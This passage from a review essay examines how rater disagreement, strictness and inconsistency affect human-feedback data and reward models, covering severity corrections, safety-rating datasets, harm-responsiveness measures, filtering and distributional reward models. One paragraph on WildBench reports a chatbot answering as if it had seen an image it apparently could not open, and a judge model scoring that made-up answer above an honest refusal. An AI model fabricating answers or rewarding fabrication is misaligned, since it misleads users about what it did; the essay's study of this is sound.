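This limits what PEBS can do for pairwise training. A rising straight line never changes the order of two replies, and PEBS correctly predicted raters' choices 68.3% of the time, the same as the shared line. Only the slope can change the gap between the replies' scores. Raj reports a 5.7% improvement in the Bradley-Terry loss, though only a minority of raters account for it.

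In another experiment, Raj relabeled preference pairs with the corrected rewards and trained new chatbots on them. Accuracy on pairs from new users rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. But a rater's correction doesn't normally change which reply in a pair gets the higher reward, so the gain may come from replacing people's choices with the reward model's, which doesn't require PEBS.

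But PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. With about three ratings per person, it did worse than the shared line, and Raj recommends waiting until there are at least five. It also pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the mean. If many of them belong to underrepresented groups, the correction will partly erase what is distinctive about their scores, and Raj recommends checking for this. In a test on data grouped by prompt instead of by rater, PEBS made errors much worse for two of the four underlying language models.

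### When the strict rater is the one who sees the faults

Correcting for severity treats a rater's strictness as a bias to remove, but she may give low scores because she reads the article and finds errors that the others miss.

Suppose half the summaries in a set each contain a small unsupported statement. A strict rater finds all of these statements, so she gives those summaries a 5 for accuracy and the others a 7. A lenient rater finds none and gives every summary a 7. Their averages are 6 and 7, so a simple correction adds half a point to each of the strict rater's scores and subtracts half a point from each of the lenient rater's.

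| Summary and rater | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, strict rater | 7 | 7.5 |
| Sound, lenient rater | 7 | 6.5 |
| Faulty, strict rater | 5 | 5.5 |
| Faulty, lenient rater | 7 | 6.5 |

The correction preserves the difference the strict rater found, since her two scores are still 2 points apart. Her 7 now counts for more than the lenient rater's 7, as it should, because she checked. In the raw scores, a sound summary that she rated ties with a faulty one that the lenient rater passed, and the correction puts the sound one ahead. However, the scale loses its fixed meaning. The instructions allow a faulty summary at most 5, but all the faulty ones now score above that.

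The result is worse if her strictness is concentrated on one system. Suppose every summary from that system has an unsupported statement, and the strict rater gives 80 of them a 5 while the lenient rater gives the other 20 a 7. The raw average is 5.4. If developers fit a model to this system alone, with a few shared summaries to link the raters, the 2-point gap looks like a difference in severity. Splitting it evenly raises the system's average to 6, further from the 5 that the instructions allow. If the strict rater had instead been harsh towards a good system, the scores could have been the same and the correction would have been right. Rater 10's scores for the human-feedback model are ambiguous in the same way.

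Psychometricians reply that estimating a rater's severity doesn't involve judging who is right. Kennedy and colleagues argue that raters don't need to give the same answers as long as each one is consistent, and that raters who agree may share a bias. They called a worker's severity "survey interpretation bias" in the first version of their paper and her "perspective" in the later version, without changing the formula. The zero point is also a convention. Developers can report every score by the strict rater's standard, or enter her severity into the hate-speech network. This answers the objection if she differs from the others only in how strict she is, but not if she knows something about particular outputs that they don't.

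To find selective strictness, researchers can look for places where the statistical model fits badly. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, treat poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept being measured. They asked nine language models to rate comments from the hate-speech corpus and added a term for each combination of language model and question. Of the 90 terms, 30 differed significantly from zero. The language models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their overall severity predicted, but generally less likely to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. A single severity figure would have hidden this. A similar term could reveal a rater who is strict only about accuracy, though it wouldn't show whether the errors she marked were real.

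Standard versions of the model don't include such terms. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that rater models commonly assume a rater's severity doesn't depend on what she is rating or how many outputs she has already rated.

Analysts may also remove raters who fit the model badly. Sachdeva and colleagues excluded workers whose answers were much more or much less predictable than the model expected, as well as workers with extreme severity. These exclusions and other checks, such as whether people had rushed, removed 24% of the workers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging raters in the top and bottom 2.5% for severity or scale use so that managers can retrain them. If only one rater checks every claim, she could look both severe and inconsistent with the model, and a project that removed or retrained her would miss the errors she finds.

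The psychometricians' reply therefore depends on someone reading what a flagged rater marked before deciding what to do about her. This is easier for factual accuracy than for hate speech, because a reader can look for the disputed statement in the article. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say that Rater 10 needs a closer look, and checking the summaries that rater scored low on accuracy against the articles would be a good start.

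## Raters who disagree about how unsafe a chatbot reply is

Raters have no article to check a chatbot reply against when they judge whether it is harmful, and two people who read it carefully may still disagree.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) set out to record such disagreements instead of settling them. They took two samples from 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe.

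| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173, from India and the US | 123, all from the US |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123 |
| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |

Most projects collect three to five ratings per conversation. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply, which was often far from obviously dangerous. *SimBench* (2025) reprints an example in which a person says they are fine and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to.

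For DICES-350, raters answered 16 safety questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations such as promoting a brand. They could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and a single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". The verdict doesn't measure severity, so someone who objected only to a product endorsement gave the same verdict as someone who saw an immediate danger to life. Raters who object to more kinds of fault are also more likely to call a reply unsafe.

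The 104 raters who remained after the removals called just over 60% of the replies safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about the rest. In-house safety experts also labeled every conversation, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. Only the experts said "unsafe" on 30% of all conversations, and only the crowd did on 4%. Training on the majority vote would therefore set a much more lenient standard than training on the experts' labels.

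Raters also disagreed within demographic groups. Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did on a measure that corrects for chance agreement. White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when agreement was measured as the share of raters who chose their group's most popular answer. The two measures can conflict because the second, which doesn't correct for chance, is high when one answer is much more common than the others. Aroyo and colleagues' only claim about differences between groups is that some characteristics influenced the ratings more than others. They add that separating sincere differences of belief from mistakes and badly designed questions takes further work.

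### Does a higher score mean more harm?

A scale lets raters express how bad a reply is, but they can also differ in how they use the scale. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) studies scores from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), so stricter raters give higher scores. Someone who gives many 4s may see a lot of harm or may just prefer the ends of scales. To find out which, Mishra and colleagues check whether the rater gives higher scores to worse violations. They call this responsiveness to severity, where "severity" means how harmful the output is, not how strict the rater is.

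Their definition has two parts:

- **Stochastic ordering.** Pick any level of harm. An output is at least as likely to exceed that level if the rater gave it a higher score than if she gave it a lower one.
- **Discrimination.** Outputs above the chosen level are at least as likely to reach any given score as outputs below it.

Neither part compares one rater's scores with another's. A rater who never scores above 2 can satisfy both if the replies she scores 2 are worse than those she scores 1. She can also fail both while using the whole scale. Unlike the severity correction applied to the news summaries, this approach allows raters to perceive harm differently.

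Nobody can observe the true level of harm, so the researchers use yes-or-no labels from other people instead. One set of labels comes from trained raters who follow written guidelines. The other comes from crowd raters, excluding the rater or group being tested. An output counts as unsafe if a crowd rater scored it at least 1. The researchers repeat this with cutoffs of 2, 3 and 4, then average the four results.

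These labels can be used in place of true harm because each "unsafe" means the output crossed somebody's threshold. If a rater's 4s are at least as likely as her 3s to cross any given threshold, they are also at least as likely to cross one drawn from a mixture of thresholds. The share of outputs labeled unsafe should then never fall as her score rises. The proof assumes that the thresholds don't depend on her scores.

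Two numbers measure how well a rater does. For stochastic ordering, let p(s) be the share of outputs labeled unsafe among those she scored s. On a five-point scale, the monotonic precision area is

MPA = (1/6) × the sum, over every score s and every lower score i that she used, of [p(s) − the highest p up to i]

The sum grows when the unsafe share rises from one score to the next and shrinks when it falls. The researchers divide the sum by 6 so that its maximum is 1, and they set negative totals to 0.

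The weighted recall area (WRA) measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe output got a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. It is the sum, over all scores s, of the chance that a safe output scored below s multiplied by the chance that an unsafe output scored exactly s. A common alternative, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), differs only in giving half credit for ties. Mishra and colleagues combine MPA and WRA with the harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

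### Three raters and 100 replies

Suppose the reference labels call 50 of 100 chatbot replies unsafe. Frank gives each of the five scores, 0 to 4, to 20 replies. Emma gives 0 to the 40 replies that Frank scored 0 or 1, and 4 to the other 60. Dan also gives 0 to those 40 replies, but picks a number from 1 to 4 at random for each of the others.

| | Frank | Emma | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share at score 0 | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
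| At score 1 | 25% | not used | 75% |
| At score 2 | 50% | not used | 75% |
| At score 3 | 75% | not used | 75% |
| At score 4 | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| MPA | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| WRA | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Combined | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

(Dan's figures are what his random choices would produce on average.)

The share of unsafe replies at each score helps distinguish how much of the scale a rater uses from how the rater responds to harm. Frank's share rises with every step up the scale. Emma uses only two scores, but their shares are quite different, so she does respond to harm, though coarsely. Dan's share is the same at every score from 1 to 4, so his use of the whole scale adds no information about harm.

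The summary figures work less well. Dan knows only what Emma knows and adds noise to his ratings, yet his combined score is almost three times hers. MPA counts a gain at every score a rater uses, and Emma has only one gain, so her MPA is (0.75 − 0.125)/6, or 0.10. WRA gives no credit for ties, and Dan's noise breaks many of his at random. Even if Emma had separated safe replies from unsafe ones perfectly, her MPA would be only 0.17 by the code that Mishra and colleagues published.

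They did intend to reward raters who use the whole scale, and they advise checking how a rater distributes her scores when her MPA is low. This check is essential because a low MPA alone could mean either a poor sense of harm or a habit of choosing 0 or 4.

### Which groups responded to which standard

Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to AI-generated images and online comments, not chatbot replies. Five trained experts had labeled each image safe or unsafe, and crowd raters had scored it from 0 to 4. The researchers divided the crowd raters into 30 groups by ethnicity, age and gender, and used each group's most common score.

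The Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA against the experts' labels, but their WRA was similar to that of the other groups. They could tell safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups, but the steps between their scores matched the experts' guidelines less closely. On sexual images, for example, Latinx raters as a whole had an MPA of 0.34 and a WRA of 0.62, compared with 0.45 and 0.64 for White raters. Given Emma's results, some of the gap in MPA could come from how raters used the scale.

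The Black groups came last on both measures when compared with the rest of the crowd, but not when compared with the experts. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines covered harms to historically marginalized groups that the crowd as a whole judged differently. Black and Latinx raters were the most responsive to the experts' standard for images that raised concerns about bias.

The second dataset contains 107,620 comments rated for toxicity. LGBTQ+ groups and groups for whom religion was important had lower MPA against the other raters. People aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores, perhaps because they knew the slang.

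A low score in these results means a group's idea of harm differs from the reference group's. Developers who train on the crowd's average will learn least from the groups that differ most from it.

### Does the same rater give the same answer twice?

All of this assumes that raters have a stable idea of harm. PluriHarms, one of the datasets on which Raj tested PEBS, allows a partial test of this assumption. To build it, Li, Mire and colleagues (*PluriHarms*, 2026) asked 100 people in the US to rate the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. They anchored the scale with a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and one about trafficking children across borders at 100. They deliberately made most of the requests borderline. Raters judged only the requests and saw no replies.

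Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many such ratings are not preferences, because people answer questions they have no opinion on or make up a judgment on the spot. In the PRISM chatbot ratings, one person scored the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

PluriHarms has no repeated requests, so researchers compared each rater's scores for pairs of similarly worded requests. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 36% of 673 comparisons. That figure overstates inconsistency, because in four of the seven pairs, one request was more harmful than the other. In one of these pairs, the first request asked how to win the trust of children under 12 and the second asked how to win that of 14- to 16-year-olds. The other three pairs, which the researchers considered equivalent, are a better test of consistency.

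| Subject of the two requests | Average ratings | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

The app pair gives the clearest evidence of unstable judgments. The averages are almost the same, yet more than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points, some upwards and some downwards. The reactor pair is harder to interpret because many raters may have thought one version was worse. That version asks for a rapid increase in reactivity while "ignoring alarms", and its average was 15 points higher.

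Evidence also suggests that raters have their own standards. Li and colleagues showed 100 of a person's ratings to GPT-4.1 and had it predict the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it saw everyone's average ratings instead. Part of this improvement may come from learning how high each person generally scores, which was the main source of Raj's gains on PRISM.

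### The 18.6% figure

To find the inconsistent raters, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme with at least five requests, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of her ratings

A ratio near 0 means that she rates everything on the theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference to how much her ratings vary. Raters with lower ratios tended to give higher harm ratings (the correlation between ratio and average rating was −0.65), and the more consistent half of raters gave ratings 13.2 points higher than the other half. The researchers conclude that inconsistency pulls the pooled ratings towards leniency rather than adding neutral noise.

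But PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and serious requests within the same theme, and a rater who distinguishes between them will have a high variance. Suppose two people rate 20 requests, and the ten worst belong to one theme. The strict rater gives 100 to the worst 15 and 0 to the rest. The lenient rater gives 100 only to the worst five. Both apply a fixed threshold and agree about which requests are worse. Within the theme, the strict rater gives 100 every time, so her ratio is 0. Half of the lenient rater's scores are 0 and half are 100, so her ratio is about 1.4. The lenient rater would count as inconsistent only because her threshold falls inside the theme. This may explain some of the −0.65 correlation.

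The paper's appendix suggests that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label for 11.3% of requests, not the 18.6% given in its best-known result. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each of 150 requests and called the request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all the raters, draws from the consistent half changed the label for 17 requests, and draws from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% figure seems to combine these two counts, which add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%.

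The paper also states that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but that figure is the gap between the two halves of the raters. Removing one half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. Discarding half the raters is also a drastic filter, and the requests were chosen because people disagree about them. Even so, changing one label in nine is a large effect for a step that developers may regard as routine cleaning.

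Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the inconsistency ratio from age, education, politics, religion, experience of online abuse and other traits. None had a statistically significant effect at the 5% level. Differences between raters accounted for only about 11% of the combined variance from raters, themes and leftover noise, and themes for about half. The ratio is therefore a weak basis for excluding people, since it depends more on the subject than on who is rating. Traits did not predict strictness well either. In Li and colleagues' analysis, more educated, male and liberal raters gave somewhat lower harm ratings, but traits explained just 2.3% of the variation.

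Ghafouri and colleagues did not train reward models on the filtered ratings, and they call it an open question whether filtering or down-weighting would improve the models. A flipped label would change the training signal, but not necessarily for the better.

### Careless raters and unusual ones

The argument for filtering is that some answers contain no information. If a person clicks at random, no formula can recover her opinion, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting such answers. But a filter may also remove people who read carefully and apply an uncommon standard. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups. They suggest instead choosing the most responsive raters from every group, which keeps all the groups but favors the members who agree most with the reference.

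Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Speed is better evidence of carelessness than identical labels are, because someone who thinks words on a screen are never unsafe would also label every conversation the same way.

Developers can check whether raters are consistent by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. But a rater who always clicks "safe" will be perfectly consistent, so developers also need gold-standard items, which are clear cases that any attentive rater should get right.

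| Check | Clicks at random | Always clicks "safe" | Reads carefully, unusual standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reply shown again | Answers change | Same answers | Mostly the same answers |
| Clear cases | Many wrong | Misses all the harmful ones | Mostly right |
| Borderline cases | No pattern | All "safe" | A steady pattern, unlike the majority's |

A rater's consistency doesn't show what standard they use. Two raters may both be consistent even if one takes "harmful" to mean physically dangerous and the other takes it to include insults. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters to find such differences.

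Comparing raters with each other also helps distinguish a shared standard from carelessness, since careless raters have no reason to make the same choices. In the image data, agreement among Black raters was 0.257 on a chance-corrected scale, compared with 0.230 between them and everyone else. They were the only ethnic group for which this difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Their scores were low against the crowd but not against the experts, which also fits a shared standard, because carelessness would have lowered both. Agreement between raters can't vindicate someone whose standard nobody else in the pool shares. The best evidence for that rater is her answers to repeated items and the reasons she gives.

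The usefulness of the clear cases, like that of any gold-standard items, depends on whether their answers are right. If the DICES researchers had used the experts' labels as the answer key, the crowd's majority label would have been marked wrong on a third of the conversations. A fairer test of attention would use only conversations on which the experts and nearly all of the crowd agree.

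## Split votes on paired answers and what reward models learn from them

A rater's severity cancels out when they compare two answers, but raters still often disagree about which answer in a pair is better. Outside researchers could rarely study these disagreements because public preference datasets either had one rater per pair or gave only a combined label. *Diverging Preferences* released the individual judgments behind two datasets with several raters per pair.

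| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Raters in total | 189 | About 1,000 |
| What each rater did | Chose the better answer or a tie, and said if it was slightly or significantly better | Scored each answer from 1 to 5 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |

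*RE-PO* (2025), a training method tested on MultiPref, counts 227 raters in the dataset. For HelpSteer2, the researchers inferred each rater's preference from the gap between the rater's two scores, treating 1 point as slight and 2 or more as significant. A pair counts as diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless all of them called it a tie or had only slight preferences. The percentages therefore leave out the mildest disagreements.

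### Ten causes of a split vote

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of them then labeled the same 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. One pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
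|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Each answer fits a different reading of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
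| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements and broken outputs | 14% | 24% |

*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most splits come from personal preferences rather than rater mistakes. The figures support this, but errors contribute to almost a quarter of the HelpSteer2 splits. The error category doesn't separate errors a rater missed from errors she saw and tolerated.

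In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a group in modular arithmetic, meaning a number whose powers produce every member of the group. One answer named Pollard's rho algorithm and the other the Sieve of Eratosthenes. Neither finds a generator, but Pollard's rho can factor a number, which helps with testing a candidate, while the sieve lists prime numbers. A rater who knows this might prefer the Pollard's rho answer, and one who doesn't might pick whichever is easier to read. A rater who fails every false answer would give both the lowest score, which counts as a tie.

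When a task is unclear, raters can mistake a reasonable answer for an error. When a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer described how robust and scalable it was, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Each answer looks wrong to a rater who interpreted the request the other way.

Refusals divide raters in a similar way. When asked for "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", one chatbot replied that it couldn't evaluate the expression and the other offered an interpretation. Many of the MultiPref disputes are about safety, for example whether a chatbot should list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. The HelpSteer2 sample has no safety disputes, probably because the dataset's creators excluded unsafe content, as Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a follow-up by the same NVIDIA group.

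### Two ways to get a 60-40 vote

If six out of ten raters choose answer A over answer B, all ten may have found the choice difficult, each with a 60% chance of picking A. Or six may have been certain that A was better because it was thorough, while the other four were certain that B was better because A contained an error.

The Bradley-Terry formula fits the same reward gap to a given split whether every rater leans towards A or a minority is certain that B is better. The best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, for a 60-40 split and ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, for a 90-10 split. With τ at 1, reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of answer A by 1.5 for the first split and by 9 for the second. When there are many answers and every pair is compared equally often, the resulting ranking is the same as a Borda count, which orders answers by how many comparisons they win.

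Developers could tell the two kinds of split apart by showing raters the same pair again. Unsure raters would repeat their first choice only 52% of the time, while certain raters would always repeat it. Developers could also ask how much better the chosen answer is. Unsure raters would tend to say "slightly better", and certain raters "significantly better".

Majority voting discards even the 60-40 split and records only that A won, as it would after a unanimous vote. The penalty for that pair therefore keeps falling as the reward gap grows beyond 0.41.

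### Confident scores for divisive answers

The researchers trained Bradley-Terry reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from 2024, using majority labels for some and every rater's label for others. On new pairs, they measured the strength of each model's preference as the Bradley-Terry probability of the answer it scored higher.

| New pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
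|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most raters call it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Raters diverge | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Raters diverge, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Training on every label made the models less confident overall but hardly helped them distinguish pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. In MultiPref, the models were most confident about the pairs that divided raters most sharply.

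The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't by itself explain this. It treats unsure raters and two opposed camps the same way, but a model that reproduced every vote would still give split pairs smaller reward gaps than unanimous ones. For new pairs, however, the model has to predict from the text which answers will divide people. When the researchers treated a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement, the AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing (0.5). Two much larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

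Developers also use language models as judges to compare finished chatbots. On MultiPref, such a judge picked a winner for 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often for diverging pairs (57%) than for agreed ones (65%).

The judge also tended to favor the same kinds of answers. When raters disagreed over a pair in which one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For ambiguous requests, it scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked for clarification 6.9.

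The researchers found similar behavior in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model to score answers to real users' requests. They read the 50 prompts that their reward model had rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge model scored the compliant answers higher every time. In one prompt, a user linked to a picture of an integral and asked for its value. GPT-4-Turbo replied that it couldn't view images and scored 3, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered as if it had seen the picture and scored 8. If Claude couldn't open the link either, the judge gave a made-up answer a higher score than an honest refusal.

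### Predicting a spread of rewards

The remedy in *Diverging Preferences* is a reward model that gives each answer two numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Together they describe a normal distribution of rewards across raters. The difference between the rewards of A and B then has

mean = μA − μB

standard deviation = √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB)

The correlation ρ accounts for raters judging similar answers alike. During training, the researchers set ρ to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant they tune on separate data.

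Fixed cutoffs turn the difference into one of five labels. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for one answer or the other, and anything larger is a significant preference. Training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predicted shares of the five labels and the raters' actual shares. This measure of mismatch is zero when the two sets of shares are identical.

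These labels let the model represent the two kinds of 60-40 vote differently. In both columns below, 60% of the distribution is on A's side of zero.

| Predicted label | Unsure raters (mean 0.2, standard deviation 0.8) | Opposed raters (mean 1, standard deviation 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 5% | 45% |
| A slightly better | 30% | 10% |
| Tie | 46% | 10% |
| B slightly better | 17% | 9% |
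| B significantly better | 2% | 27% |

To find divisive pairs, the researchers calculate |μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB), where λ is another tuned constant. The value is low when the two means are close compared with the spread of opinion.

For HelpSteer2, they also trained a model that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5. It measures how divisive an answer is by multiplying the probabilities of a 1 and a 5. In the table, accuracy is how often a model picked the answer a rater preferred, and detection is the AUROC for finding divisive pairs.

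| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Normal distribution | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Probability of each score | – | – | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The normal-distribution model got better at detecting disagreement without losing accuracy. Training on ties and preference strength probably helped, because a 2023 model that ignored both was only 53% accurate on MultiPref. Detection is still weak, with an AUROC of 0.62, which may be good enough to pick out prompts for people to review but not to decide automatically which pairs to drop.

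A normal distribution also has a single peak, so it only roughly describes two opposed groups of raters. The model that predicts each score can put most of its probability on 1 and 5, which may be why it detects disagreement better. But since it learns from absolute ratings, some of the spread may come from differences in how harshly raters score.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes another reward model that predicts a mean and a spread. The model was trained on HelpSteer2, with additional "anchor" data to guide the estimates.

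### A margin for expected disagreement

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep one reward per answer and change the training penalty. They estimate how far people would agree about a pair and require a larger reward gap when agreement is high. If k out of n judgments favor the first answer, the margin is

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

and the penalty becomes

−log σ(r of the chosen answer − r of the rejected answer − m)

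where σ is now the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, not a standard deviation. Ten judgments that all agree give a margin of 1, a 9-1 split gives 0.8, a 6-4 split gives 0.2 and an even split gives 0. If the chosen answer leads by 1, the penalty is 0.69 after a unanimous vote and 0.31 after an even split, so the unanimous pair pushes the scores apart more strongly.

When raters split evenly on a pair of answers, the dataset still records one winner, so training pushes the two answers' scores apart. The margin gives more influence to pairs that raters agree on, but it does not train the model to score disputed answers equally.

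Collecting ten human judgments per pair would be expensive, so Padmakumar and colleagues had Llama-3 70B judge each pair ten times with some randomness. They trained a small reward model and tested it on 150 pairs from six datasets. Three people estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each answer, and the researchers compared the average estimates with the model's predictions.

| Test pairs | Correlation without margin | Correlation with margin |
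|---|---|---|
| Several answers could be correct (106 pairs) | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Only one correct answer (44 pairs) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| From datasets used in training (100 pairs) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| From other datasets (50 pairs) | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The margin helped with open questions but not with questions that have one correct answer, where factual errors matter most. The test was also small, and correlations fell on two of the six datasets. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed on whether language models can stand in for a varied group of people. Ten judgments from one model are not independent. If Llama misses the same false statement every time and prefers the faulty answer, the margin is as large as possible. The margin favors whichever answer the dataset records as the winner, so if the original rater missed the error too, it strengthens the preference for the wrong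 answer.

Wang and colleagues tested margins based on how strongly raters preferred an answer, from 1 for slightly better to 3 for much better. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer, a model trained from scratch scored 91.5 both with and without this margin. Multiplying the whole penalty by the strength of preference instead gave 92.7. Because they averaged the strength over three raters, this method also gives less weight to pairs on which raters partly disagree. For example, ratings of 3, 3 and 1 become 2 after rounding.

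### Dropping disputed pairs or keeping them

Developers can also leave disputed pairs out of the training data. Wang and colleagues give an unusually full account of how they did this for HelpSteer2-Preference:

1. Ask three to five raters to compare two answers, from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They can't choose a tie, but they can reject both answers as invalid.
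2. Keep the three ratings closest to each other, average them and round the result.
3. Drop the pair if those three ratings span more than 2 points. This removed 10% of pairs.
4. Drop the pair if the average rounds to zero. This removed another 22% of those left.

The two filters removed about 30% of the pairs and left 7,118. Quadratic weighted kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.84 after the third step and to 0.88 after the fourth. Wang and colleagues see the increase as evidence of reliable data, but removing ratings that disagree raises agreement whether or not the remaining ratings are right.

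The second step can reverse the result. If three raters miss a subtle error in the first answer and slightly prefer it, while two notice the error and much prefer the second answer, their ratings are −1, −1, −1, 3 and 3. The average is 0.6, which rounds to a slight preference for the second answer, but the rule keeps only the three −1s and records a unanimous preference for the first.

The filters improved the RewardBench score. Wang and colleagues' model scored 93.7 with them, 92.7 when they kept the pairs with widely spread ratings, and 92.3 when they also used all the ratings instead of the closest three. The 0.4-point gap between the last two scores is small enough to be chance. They didn't report a score for keeping the pairs whose ratings averaged zero. RewardBench marks one answer in each pair as correct, so it can't show how a model handles questions that divide people.

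Later results are less favorable to filtering. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that relabeling discarded pairs and adding them back improved the reward models, and cautions that not all discarded pairs are wrong or useless. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a controlled test on a commercial chat system, with three raters per pair. Reward models trained on all the conflicting labels still predicted unanimous choices well. But when the tests used one rater's label per pair, trained and untrained models looked almost the same, so in that project disagreement did more harm to the test data than to the training data. Because the raters judged how engaging the replies were, the result may not hold for factual errors.

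*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) separates noise from disagreement differently. If one rater labels two answers "good" and "normal" and another labels them "good" and "bad", both prefer the first, and the reward model learns from the difference in degree. The researchers treat labels that contradict the preferred order as errors and filter them out. This keeps the labels from Nora and Paul, who both prefer answer A, but could remove those from Rita, who prefers B because she penalizes errors more heavily.

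Some developers instead keep every pair and give less weight to raters who seem unreliable. *RE-PO* estimates how reliable each MultiPref rater is, and it improved on ordinary direct preference optimization with two language models. Automatic judges, which tend to pick a side on divisive pairs, measured those gains. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) found an average reliability of 0.65 on MultiPref, with most raters between 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest estimates came mainly from people who had rated very few pairs. Since so many MultiPref disputes are about length or format, a low estimate may often reflect unusual taste rather than careless work.

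Papers vary in how much they disclose about rater disagreement. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports that 15% of samples were removed because raters couldn't agree on a winner, and gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 for its raters, a small group of PhD students. That figure is useful, but without the individual labels, nobody else can check whether the disagreements on the removed samples came from mistakes or real differences of opinion.

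### Errors that a confident tone hides

Filtering by agreement can't remove a mistake that every rater misses. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes raters more likely to miss mistakes.

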